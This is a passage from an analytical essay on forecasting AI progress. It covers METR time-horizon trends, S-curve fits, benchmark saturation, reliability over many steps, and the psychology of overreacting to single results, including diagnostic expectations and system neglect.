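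In this simple case the growth rate can only fall, but METR's measured growth rate has risen. The two-part model can account for the rise because its bracketed term includes a 1. While reasoning is weak, that term stays close to 1 and adds almost nothing to growth. Once reasoning improves, its growth adds to the base model's. A new technology can therefore speed up progress, and continued exponential growth requires a supply of new technologies. Ge and colleagues read METR's forecast as a bet that further breakthroughs will arrive in time, and say the data can't show whether they will.

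An observer who correctly sees that one technology is leveling off can still be wrong about AI progress overall. The slower improvement of base models in 2024 would have been good evidence of a plateau if reasoning models had not appeared that September.

### The fitted curve and later models

In Ge and colleagues' first fit, the inflection point is on 6 June 2025, when the horizon is half its ceiling. METR measured horizons of 92 minutes for o3, released before that date, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released after it. The ceiling in that fit was therefore roughly three to four hours.

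Later models passed it quickly. The table compares METR's measurements with an exponential that starts at GPT-5's horizon and doubles every 196 days, the rate METR estimated for the whole period since 2019.

| METR's reading published | Model | 50% time horizon | Exponential from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 2.3 hours |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 3.7 hours |
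| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 4.6 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 40 hours | 12 hours |

METR's time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.5, 4 hours and 50 minutes, was already above the ceiling. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) uses this estimate as its example. METR had published it seven weeks before the date of Ge and colleagues' preprint, but Opus 4.5 was not among the preprint's 15 models. Opus 4.6 followed eleven days after the preprint, and even the bottom of its very wide interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling. The long-run exponential was also too low, though by much less.

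The two-part model left more room for growth. Its projection stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026, when a line drawn from GPT-5 reaches about seven hours. By then both of the model's S-curves were past half their ceilings, so their product could grow less than fourfold, to under 30 hours. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a working week exceeds that limit. However, that figure comes from METR's newer tasks, and Faisal notes that most of the human completion times for those tasks are estimates.

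These results are evidence against a ceiling of a few hours on tasks that a program can check. Progress on other kinds of work may still follow a lower or slower curve, as Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data. METR's November update added open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

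Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible, and said they wanted to show how fragile existing forecasts were rather than provide a rigorous forecast of their own. *Position*, a later version for the machine-learning conference ICML, has the firmer subtitle "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially" but repeats that aim and adds a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts. Their own curve's forecast was wrong, but their main point about fragility still holds. Two curves that fitted the same 15 models well gave very different forecasts for the following year, and both were too low.

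### False ceilings and real ones

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to the paper in May 2026 with *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten. ("Sigmoid" is another word for an S-curve.) Alexander accepts that every exponential must end, but objects to assuming it will end just when somebody is analysing it. A chart in the essay shows the next model released after Ge and colleagues' analysis lying above their fitted curve.

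Alexander adds two older examples. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly predicted that annual solar installations would level off, but they kept growing. The United Nations repeatedly projected that the decline in some countries' birth rates would slow, but the rates kept falling at the same pace. Birth rates can't fall forever, and Alexander notes that South Korea's may recently have stopped falling, but well after the United Nations first expected.

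Forecasters in both cases knew that the trend had to end, and treated this as evidence that it would end soon. They repeated the error in edition after edition, which shows that a failed forecast doesn't necessarily lead people to change the assumption behind it. But Alexander chose these examples because the forecasters were wrong. A fair test would also count the trends that people extended too far and those that flattened when forecasters expected, which are common enough to make trend damping a sensible habit.

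Alexander's example of a real ceiling is the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. Each generation improved until it reached its limits, and then a better one replaced it. By Alexander's account, the last was the ramjet, which reached its limit at about 3,500 kilometres per hour. Nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor, so the record still stands.

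The airspeed record supports parts of both arguments. An observer who declared progress over when propellers reached their limit would have been wrong, as Alexander warns. But the sequence of new technologies did eventually stop, as Ge and colleagues' model allows, for reasons of money and demand as well as physics. An observer could not have told from the long history of successful replacements which one would be the last.

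### How long an unexplained trend lasts

Alexander recommends Lindy's law for trends whose causes nobody understands. Under this law, such a trend will last, on average, about as long again as it already has. AI's rapid improvement had lasted seven years, counting from 2019, so by this law it would last about another seven. Alexander puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%.

The calculation assumes that an observer arrives at a random moment in the trend's life. If the trend has lasted a years, the chance that it lasts at least s more is

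P = a / (a + s)

A trend will continue for at least as long as it already has only if the observer has arrived in its first half, which has a probability of one half. By the same reasoning, a trend that has lasted seven years has a 7/9 chance of lasting at least two more and a 2/9 chance, or 22%, of ending within two years.

This formula describes a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, in which very long durations are fairly common. The general form is P = (a / (a + s))^k, and the data on AI don't determine k. When k is 1, the median time remaining is seven years, but the average is infinite. The usual wording of the rule implies an average of seven years, which requires k to be 2 and raises the chance of an end within two years to 40%. Alexander admits not knowing what it means to assume a Pareto distribution for AI.

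The answer also depends on which trend one is timing:

| Trend counted from | Exponent k | Chance of ending within two years of May 2026 | Median time remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 | 18% | 9 years |
| 2019 | 1 | 22% | 7 years |
| 2019 | 2 | 40% | 2.9 years |
| September 2024, the first reasoning models | 1 | 55% | 1.7 years |

The difference between 22% and 55% matters a great deal because, at a doubling time of 3.6 months, two more years would multiply the time horizon by about 100, from a working week to roughly two years of work. In this argument, a trend "ends" whenever its shape changes, even if it speeds up, as the slower trend before September 2024 did.

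Lindy's law is most useful against the opposite mistake of being sure that growth will stop this year only because all growth stops eventually. That reason gives no grounds for picking this year over any of the next five. But the law is a way of expressing ignorance, and even a little knowledge of what drives the trend should replace it.

### Looking for the ceiling in the causes

Sometimes the ceiling is known in advance. An epidemic can't infect more people than there are, and a test score can't exceed 100%. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* makes this point about a chart of GDPval, a benchmark that compares AI with human experts. The exponential on that chart was at 87% in early March 2026 and doubled every 237 days, so it had to fail by April, when it would have passed 100%. But this is a limit of the test, and AI systems may keep improving after they reach it.

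The time horizon has no such built-in maximum, so a forecast of its ceiling must be based on what drives its growth. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January 2026 update, attributes much of the recent speed of progress to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. A company could expand this training very quickly when it used only a small share of the company's computing power. Once the training takes up a sizeable share, it can't grow much faster than total computing power. The article therefore forecasts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027.

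This is a better argument than drawing an S-curve through past results because it gives a cause and a date, and other people can check the spending. It could still fail if something else speeds up progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but one that appears only at a higher level of capability would not have shown up yet.

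If growth slowed in 2026, it would be hard to detect from time horizons alone. METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours in February. Doubling every 3.6 months would have raised that to 68 hours by November, but the estimate for GPT-6 Astra that month was about 40. A logistic curve that starts with the same doubling time and fits both estimates has a ceiling of 80 hours and an inflection point in November 2026. But the bottom of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 hours. If that was its true horizon, the same doubling time predicts only 30 hours for November, and Astra's 40 would mean that progress sped up.

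## What benchmarks and everyday use show of the curve

Most people judge AI progress by test scores in the news and by their own requests to a chatbot or coding tool, and few follow time horizons or capability indices. Test scores and personal use can both make steady progress look like a long stall followed by a leap, and neither shows further progress once a model gets nearly everything right.

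### Steady progress in percentages

The odds of success are the ratio of successes to failures, so a score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. In the formulas behind METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, steady progress multiplies a model's odds on a given task by the same factor in each period, so the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line. Going from 2% to 4%, from 50% to 67% or from 90% to 95% roughly doubles the odds, so the three steps are nearly equal on a logarithmic scale. In percentage points, the gains are 2, 17 and 5.

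The table shows an imaginary benchmark whose questions are all equally hard. The odds of a correct answer start at 1 to 64 and double every 3.6 months, the recent doubling time of METR's time horizon.

| Months | Odds of success | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 64 | 1.5% | |
| 3.6 | 1 to 32 | 3.0% | 1.5 |
| 7.2 | 1 to 16 | 5.9% | 2.9 |
| 10.8 | 1 to 8 | 11.1% | 5.2 |
| 14.4 | 1 to 4 | 20.0% | 8.9 |
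| 18.0 | 1 to 2 | 33.3% | 13.3 |
| 21.6 | 1 to 1 | 50.0% | 16.7 |
| 25.2 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 28.8 | 4 to 1 | 80.0% | 13.3 |
| 32.4 | 8 to 1 | 88.9% | 8.9 |
| 36.0 | 16 to 1 | 94.1% | 5.2 |
| 39.6 | 32 to 1 | 97.0% | 2.9 |
| 43.2 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% | 1.5 |

In the first 11 months the score rises by less than ten points, and a journalist could reasonably write that AI can't do these tasks. Over the next 22 months it rises by 78 points. In the last 11 months it again rises by less than ten, which can make it look as if progress has stopped.

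Random error makes the ends of the run even harder to read. On a test of 228 questions, the move from 50% to 67% is between three and four times the standard error of the difference, so it would be hard to miss. The moves from 1.5% to 3% and from 97% to 98.5% are about as large as the standard error, so two models that far apart could easily come out in the wrong order. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates better models from worse ones, and a test that is far too hard also fails to separate them.

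Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, so scores rise more gradually than they would if every question were equally hard. Benchmarks also contain mistakes. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model scores about 97%, and progress seems to stop there. By then researchers have usually built a harder test from questions that current models fail, so published scores start low again and the cycle repeats. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of this by estimating the difficulty of many benchmarks together, but news reports more often quote the newest benchmark on its own.

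### Reliability over many steps

Long tasks add a second distortion. Suppose a task has n steps, the AI gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance of completing the task correctly is pⁿ.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0% | 7 steps |
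| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% raises the success rate on a 100-step task from 37% to 90%, even though the change per step looks trivial. Because errors become a tenth as frequent, the feasible task becomes ten times longer. If the error rate keeps falling by the same proportion each year, the length of feasible tasks therefore grows exponentially, and at a doubling time of 3.6 months it grows tenfold in about a year. Someone who tried a 100-step task once a year would see AI go from almost always failing to sometimes succeeding to usually succeeding in two years.

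Whether a tool is worth using can change even more abruptly. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand, and instructing an AI and checking its work takes half an hour. If the AI fails, the person still has to do the job. With a success rate of 37%, using the AI takes 68 minutes on average, longer than doing the job by hand. At 90% it takes 36 minutes. The break-even point is 50%, so a worker who tried the tool just before it reached that rate and rightly rejected it would soon be losing time by not using it.

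The assumption that mistakes are independent is crude, because AI agents can notice and repair errors, and their failures tend to cluster on particular tasks. Fithian and Drew Nguyen found that when an AI attempted one of METR's tasks several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. This makes progress look even more sudden to someone with one particular task in mind, since the AI may fail at it every time for several model generations and then succeed nearly every time.

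The model also cannot be applied directly to time horizons. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), which analyses tens of thousands of METR's published runs, cautions that a result about the number of steps applies to hours of human work only with a further assumption. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) tried a related idea on mathematical programming problems. It assumed that success decays exponentially with the time a person needs, as it would if the risk of failure were the same in every minute. This gave nearly the same ranking of AI models as METR's curve, and horizons of a similar size.

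The two curves differ much more at high reliability. For a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a constant risk of failure per minute gives a 99% horizon of 35 minutes. METR's formula gives about 12 minutes if the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is roughly the ratio in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks and a few broken ones could spoil the result. METR expects them to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons. On that assumption, a business that needs 99% reliability is about two years behind the headline figure, on an equally steep curve.

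### METR's November 2026 update

Time horizons avoid the ceiling of a percentage score only while the best models still fail some tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took its human contractors eight hours or less. METR's January 2026 expansion raised the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but the best models soon solved many of those too.

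A small number of tasks can also distort the trend. In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), the blogger shash42 counted only six samples between two and four hours for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, most of them from cybersecurity contests. The post pointed out that a company could lengthen its model's measured horizon by training it on such contests. By April 2026, Lee was warning in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

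On November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's replacement task set, which focuses on abilities that matter for AI research and development. The basic method is the same, but the new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. On these tasks the horizon still doubles about every 3.6 months, and GPT-6 Astra's is about 40 hours.

Longer tasks let METR measure stronger models, but timing how long people take to complete them takes a lot of skilled work. METR usually has about four people attempt each task, so a 40-hour task requires about 160 hours, or a month of work for one person, and some attempts may fail. METR therefore relies on estimates of the completion time for most of the new tasks.

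Errors in these estimates could affect the apparent growth rate as well as the level. If the estimates for only the newest tasks were twice as long as they should be, the latest models would appear one doubling better than they are. Over two years, a true doubling time of 4.2 months would then look like 3.6 months, though both are very fast. Corrections could also go the other way, since ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts at METR's older tasks raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

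METR also gave the models work that calls for judgement. They designed new evaluations of AI and, in a separate exercise, scored philosophical arguments, which they did worse than people. Newsroom America, citing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But it adds that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

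The two statements do not fit together well, but they show how much the progress people see depends on how the result is expressed. A count of useful designs is zero and shows no progress, while the ratings show models improving from clearly inadequate to borderline within a year. Progress near the bottom of a log-odds table looks like this.

A plausible cause of the weaker results is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. It is harder to use for tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is vague or takes months to appear. People disagree about how far the gains on checkable work will carry over to other work. Benchmark horizons are already 33 to 41 times as long as those that Naam derives from work inside OpenAI and Google. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-check tasks will remain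 difficult to establish. The time horizon is good evidence of rapid progress in software and similar work, but much weaker evidence about jobs that consist mostly of judgement.

### Jumps that were easier than they looked

Even on checkable tasks, jumps of the same size on METR's chart can represent large or small improvements. Fithian and Nguyen found that tasks hardly got harder for AIs as the time humans needed rose from about 2 minutes to 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

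In METR's formula, a task's difficulty is a straight-line function of the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. Replacing that line with a flexible curve, the same for every AI, revealed the flat stretch.

To check that the curve was not just following noise, they split the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their two versions of the model predicted better on average than the straight line on all twelve measures. The improvement was greatest for AIs of GPT-4's generation, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

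The best horizon rose from 4 minutes to 15, almost two doublings on the chart. But success rates rose less at every task length than they did in other jumps of that size. A user at the time could have been right to feel that the new models were not four times as good.

This correction doesn't undermine the overall trend, which Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge. For the strongest AIs, the straight line and the flexible curve give nearly the same horizons. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, those estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart therefore seems to track a general ability at these tasks quite well, even where its labels in minutes are misleading. But there could be another flat stretch among tasks that take days or weeks, and a future model could move through it quickly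 and look like a breakthrough. A steep stretch could instead slow the growth in measured horizons even if models were improving as fast as ever.

### Ceilings and floors

A user's opinion of a model often depends on its worst answers, which an average score does not show. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has an 86% chance of answering five questions in a row correctly. Someone who asks it five questions a day would therefore get at least one wrong answer about one day a week.

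AI ability also varies widely between kinds of work. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Its original tests consist mostly of clean, well-specified problems, and AI agents did worse on the messier ones. They also did substantially worse when METR judged the result as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check.

Two people can therefore form opposite opinions of the same model from accurate observations, because one may see its best work on a well-defined programming problem while the other sees its worst on a messy office task.

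### Why users stop noticing improvement

Most people ask an AI for fairly easy things, such as a summary, a recipe or a polite email. If the odds of success on such requests are 64 to 1, as at the end of the table, a person who makes ten a week would see a failure about once every six or seven weeks, and about half of such users would see none in a typical month. A new model with ten times better odds would fail about once in 64 weeks. That improvement is a year's progress at the recent rate, but few users would notice it within the first month, which may have contributed to the cool reception of GPT-5 in 2025. This is a calculation rather than a finding about real users, and it leaves out improvements in style and speed. But it suggests that people who use AI every day for the same easy tasks can be poor judges of its progress.

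People may also become stricter about what counts as a fault as faults become rarer. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people a long series of dots that ranged from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. At first about half the dots were blue. When the researchers made blue dots rare, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The shift persisted even when the researchers warned people about it or offered money for consistent answers. It also appeared when people judged whether faces looked threatening and whether research proposals were unethical.

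If the same thing happens with AI, a user who once complained about invented facts will complain about clumsy phrasing when those become rare, and will feel that the model is as faulty as ever. Levari and colleagues did not study AI users, so this is an extrapolation from their work on colours, faces and research proposals. Stricter standards are sometimes justified, because a person who trusts an AI with more important work has good reason to demand more of it. But it is a mistake to treat a constant number of complaints as evidence of constant quality.

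What people count as intelligence shifts in a similar way. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the remark that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. In the same book, Hofstadter predicted that a chess program able to beat anyone would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but it could only play chess.

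Chess turned out to be a poor test of general intelligence, so it was reasonable to drop it. Critics who change their test may be correcting a bad one or avoiding an unwelcome result, and often we can tell which only if they said beforehand what would count. Either way, someone who stops counting a task as a sign of intelligence once AI can do it will always judge AI to be equally far from intelligence. *The AI Effect* (Santoro and Monin, 2023) reports experimental signs of such a shift. People who had read about advances in AI rated distinctively human traits as more essential to being human. The experiment didn't follow people who were using AI as it improved.

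Many opinions about AI are also out of date. Under the table's assumptions, if a model succeeded at a task 10% of the time a year ago, its successor now succeeds 53% of the time. But people seldom repeat a request that failed. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, even a cold one. In their simulations, learners who had a bad early experience with an option avoided it afterwards and so never discovered that they had underrated it, while learners who had overrated an option kept choosing it and discovered their mistake.

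Denrell and March modelled choices in general and did not study AI. The effect should be stronger when an option keeps improving, because even an accurate first impression becomes outdated. Users who gave up on AI after one bad experience would underestimate it. Those who kept using it would have more recent evidence, but not necessarily a better sense of how much it helps them.

### Developers who felt faster

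In the METR study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested that sense directly. They recruited 16 programmers to work on 246 real tasks in software projects they already knew well, and randomly chose whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

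The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI, a figure still included in summaries of METR's work such as *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. On average, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but the developers thought it had taken 80.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and spent time reading and correcting the rest. They resemble the worker whose AI succeeds 37% of the time, and who spends more time instructing and checking it than its successes save. The trial was small, and its participants were experts on large projects, where AI had the least to add. It is good evidence that people can misjudge even whether AI helps or hinders their own work, but it is a weak basis for conclusions about other workers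 or later models.

METR's next experiment, which began in August 2025, suggested that AI sped developers up. In February 2026, METR estimated that developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (with a range from 38% less to 9% more), and that newly recruited developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include no effect, and METR considered the estimates unreliable and thought they probably understated the speedup. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the experiment was missing tasks on which AI helped most. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

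METR concluded that AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year before, and began redesigning the experiment. By November it estimated that AI might have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, in a study that Newsroom America describes as heavily redacted. That estimate covers a whole company's research rather than the time one programmer spends on a task, so it can't be compared directly with the 19% slowdown. But anyone who still cites the slowdown to describe current AI is relying on a result from models that were by then more than a year and a half old.

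## Why single pieces of news move beliefs too far

Opinion about AI swings back and forth, which exponential growth bias can't explain. People must also be changing their minds too much in response to each new result. Psychologists and economists have measured this kind of overreaction in laboratories, forecasting tournaments and markets. They have also found that people often underreact, especially to strong evidence.

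### What one release adds to a trend

Suppose twelve leading AI models are released at equal intervals over two years, and their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise by exactly 14 points a year, the recent pace. A thirteenth model follows about two months later and scores four points above that trend, a big surprise equivalent to about one extra doubling of the time horizon. But the best-fitting straight line through all thirteen scores rises by 14.7 points a year, hardly faster than before.

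Someone who compares only the last two models sees a gain of 6.5 points in two months, a pace of 36 points a year. If the fourteenth model then falls exactly on the old trend line, it scores 1.5 points less than the thirteenth, and the same person sees progress going backwards.

A new model can be excellent evidence of what AI can do today, but a forecast several years ahead depends mostly on the growth rate. The long series of earlier results is strong evidence of that rate, and a single release adds little to it. The release still draws more attention, because it comes with demonstrations and headlines while the trend line looks much as it did last month.

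### Weak signals and strong ones

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, tested how people's reactions to a signal depend on how informative it is. They told 500 online participants that a computer had picked a green or a purple deck of cards, with equal probability. The green deck might contain 55% diamonds and 45% spades, and the purple deck the reverse. Participants saw one card from the chosen deck and stated the chance that the deck was green. In this example, the correct answer after seeing a diamond is 55%. The researchers used 16 signal strengths, from almost identical decks (50.5% against 49.5%) to very different ones (95.3% against 4.7%).

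They defined the strength of a signal as S = log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of the more common suit. The answers fitted this formula:

perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76

Because the exponent is below 1, people overestimate the strength of weak signals and underestimate the strength of strong ones. The switch happens when p is about 64%.

| Correct answer | Answer implied by the formula | Weight on the signal (1 = correct) |
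|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51.9% | 1.9 |
| 55% | 56.5% | 1.3 |
| 60% | 60.9% | 1.1 |
| 75% | 72.1% | 0.9 |
| 90% | 83.3% | 0.7 |
| 95% | 88.1% | 0.7 |

Augenblick and colleagues think that people can't tell exactly how informative a card is, so they shift their estimate of its strength towards what they consider normal. Harvey and Reimers explained trend damping in a similar way. Earlier researchers had mostly concluded that people react too little to evidence, but had hardly studied weak signals. A survey of the field covered more than 500 experimental conditions from 21 papers, and none used a signal below 60%.

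Answering 52% instead of 51% after a single weak signal hardly matters. The error builds up when weak signals keep coming, as they do in AI news. Twenty signals of 51%, all pointing the same way, should move a person from 50% to 69%. Someone who gave each one the weight in the table would reach 82%.

Over twelve rounds, participants learned to put less weight on weak signals. Those who said they followed the news closely also overreacted less. People who follow AI every week may therefore overreact less than people who see only occasional headlines.

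### Checking whether beliefs move too much

Outside the laboratory nobody knows the correct answer, but Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, found a way to detect overreaction without knowing it. They measure a person's uncertainty about an event as p × (1 − p), where p is the probability the person gives it. Uncertainty is therefore largest at 50% and zero when the person is sure. If someone uses evidence correctly, the squared changes in p add up, on average, to the fall in uncertainty.

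Someone who starts at 50% has an uncertainty of 0.25, so the squares of their changes in belief should add up to 0.25 on average by the time the answer is known. A single swing from 30% to 70% already adds 0.16. A person who makes such swings every few months is probably overreacting, whatever the news was, though one person's record is seldom conclusive. Augenblick and Rabin would need a total above 2.69, or about 17 of these swings, to reject correct updating with 95% confidence.

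The test is more powerful with many people. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 forecasters who had predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Forecasters who changed their beliefs too much on one question tended to do so on others.

Augenblick and colleagues then applied the test to prices from betting on more than 20,000 sporting events and from options on the S&P 500. Prices moved too much when the outcome was still far away and a day's news could reveal little about it. They tended to move too little close to the outcome, when news was more informative. For the options, the change came about two weeks before they expired. What AI will do in 2030 is a distant outcome, the kind for which these markets overreacted to news.

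The test needs probabilities for events that either happen or don't. Many people instead state their view of AI as the year they expect some milestone. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no amount of back-and-forth in such an estimate is enough by itself to show an error. A forecaster who thinks the milestone could come at any time within a century can reasonably revise the expected year by a lot.

### Striking evidence and reliable evidence

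In the card experiment, each signal was a single card. Real evidence also varies in quantity, and people handle this badly too. *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (Griffin and Tversky, 1992) found that people focus too much on how striking evidence is and too little on how reliable it is.

Suppose a coin lands on one side 70% of the time, but nobody knows which side. Each head beyond the number of tails multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 7/3. Four heads in five tosses is a surplus of three, so the probability that the coin favours heads is 93%. Thirty-two heads in sixty tosses is a surplus of four, which raises the probability to 97%. Yet people find four heads in five more convincing, because 80% is a more striking proportion than 53%. A surprising AI release is like the five tosses, and a long record of regular gains is like the sixty. *The Effect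 of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets* (Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2001) found that the strength of evidence (here, the proportion of heads) and its weight (the number of tosses) also affect trading and prices in laboratory markets.

*Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) extended the idea to a process that can change. In the experiments, a computer drew balls from a mostly red urn and could switch permanently to a mostly blue one before any draw. Participants knew the mix of colors in each urn and the probability of a switch before each draw, and had to judge from the balls drawn whether the switch had happened.

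A blue ball is always evidence of a switch, but the strength of that evidence varies widely. If a switch has a 2% chance of happening, and the first urn is 60% red and the second 40%, a blue ball on the first draw means a 3% chance that the switch has happened. If a switch has a 20% chance, and the urns are 90% and 10% red, the same ball means a 69% chance. Participants distinguished far too little between such situations. They responded to the ball and neglected the process that had produced it, an error that Massey and Wu call system neglect.

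In the first experiment, 40 people stated probabilities. They reacted too little in 11 of the 12 conditions, most of all when switches were frequent and the balls were informative. The second experiment, with 32 people, used sequences whose correct answer was about the same in every condition, which ruled out random errors near the ends of the scale as the cause of the pattern. People tended to overestimate the chance of a switch when switches were rare and the balls uninformative, and to underestimate it in the opposite case.

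The third experiment asked 50 people to predict the colour of the next ball. They changed their prediction 42% more often than a perfect reasoner would have. In the most stable and noisy condition, they first bet on blue when the chance that the switch had happened averaged only 11%. In the most changeable and precise condition, they waited until it was 90%. A later brain-imaging study with the same main title, *Detecting Regime Shifts*, found system neglect again.

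AI progress seems closer to the stable, noisy urn. If its growth rate changes about once in five years and a leading model appears every month, fewer than 2% of releases mark a change. An observer who sees a surprising score from a single release should usually still believe that the old trend continues.

The contrast between the first and third experiments may also matter for public debate. Massey and Wu suggest that people who state probabilities adjust them too slowly from where they started, whereas people who must choose between two colours can't make small adjustments and have to switch from one to the other. A commentator who feels obliged to call AI either a revolution or a bubble faces the same kind of choice, and could change sides too often even if their underlying probability moved too little.

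### Diagnostic expectations and a worked swing

An economic theory called diagnostic expectations models overreaction mathematically. It assumes that people overweight whatever the latest news has made more likely. *Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2017) introduces the theory with an example about hair color. About 10% of Irish people have red hair, compared with 1% of people worldwide. Red hair therefore comes to mind when someone thinks of the Irish, although half of them have dark brown hair.

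In the model, a person multiplies each true share by

(share among the Irish / share in the world)^θ

and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. The number θ (theta) measures how strong the distortion is. With θ = 1, the person would think that 41% of Irish people have red hair and only 12% have dark brown hair.

In forecasting, a person compares the future as it looks now with the future as it looked before the news. A good result makes favourable outcomes more likely than they were, so those outcomes come to mind and crowd out the others. For a simple type of process with normally distributed shocks, Bordalo and colleagues show that the average forecast becomes

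belief = rational estimate + θ × (rational estimate − previous rational estimate)

Beliefs are rational when θ = 0, and people react to news twice as strongly as they should when θ = 1. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2022) report in *Overreaction and Diagnostic Expectations in Macroeconomics* that several studies of forecasting surveys found a reaction of about this second size.

Suppose AI's time horizon has been growing by 2.0 doublings a year. A strong release raises the rational estimate to 2.2, and a weak one later brings it back to 2.0. The table shows the growth that a rational observer and an observer with θ = 1 would expect over the next three years.

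| Moment | Rational estimate (doublings a year) | Belief with θ = 1 | Rational: horizon in three years | θ = 1: horizon in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 2.0 | 2.0 | 64 times today's | 64 times today's |
| After the strong release | 2.2 | 2.4 | 97 times | 147 times |
| After the weak release | 2.0 | 1.8 | 64 times | 42 times |
| After a release that changes nothing | 2.0 | 2.0 | 64 times | 64 times |

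After the weak release, the rational observer's forecast falls by about a third, from 97 to 64. The other observer's falls by more than two-thirds, from 147 to 42. The other observer overshoots upwards and then downwards, so their estimate of the growth rate falls three times as far. Over three years, compounding turns a modest disagreement about the rate into a very large one about the result.

Beliefs can also fall without any bad news. If the release after the strong one only confirms the new rate of 2.2, the rational estimate doesn't change and the last term of the formula becomes zero. The second observer's belief drops from 2.4 to 2.2 and their forecast from 147 to 97, so a model exactly as good as the trend implies would feel like a disappointment.

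People who overreact this way can also have exponential growth bias. Someone with both, and an accuracy of a = 0.5 in Levy and Tasoff's formula, would expect a horizon of about 22 times today's after the strong release and about 12 times after the weak one. Both forecasts are far below 64, so this person expects too little even after the strong release.

The evidence for diagnostic expectations comes mainly from surveys about business. Bordalo and colleagues describe a survey of finance chiefs at large American companies between 1998 and 2012. When recent profits had been high, they expected more earnings growth than their companies achieved. Similarly, after stock analysts raised their forecasts of long-term earnings growth, actual growth tended to fall short of them.

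A group's average forecast may respond slowly to news even when every member overreacts to the information they have seen, because each member has seen only some of what is available. The average expert opinion about AI can therefore move slowly while individual experts' opinions swing widely.

### How other people amplify the swing

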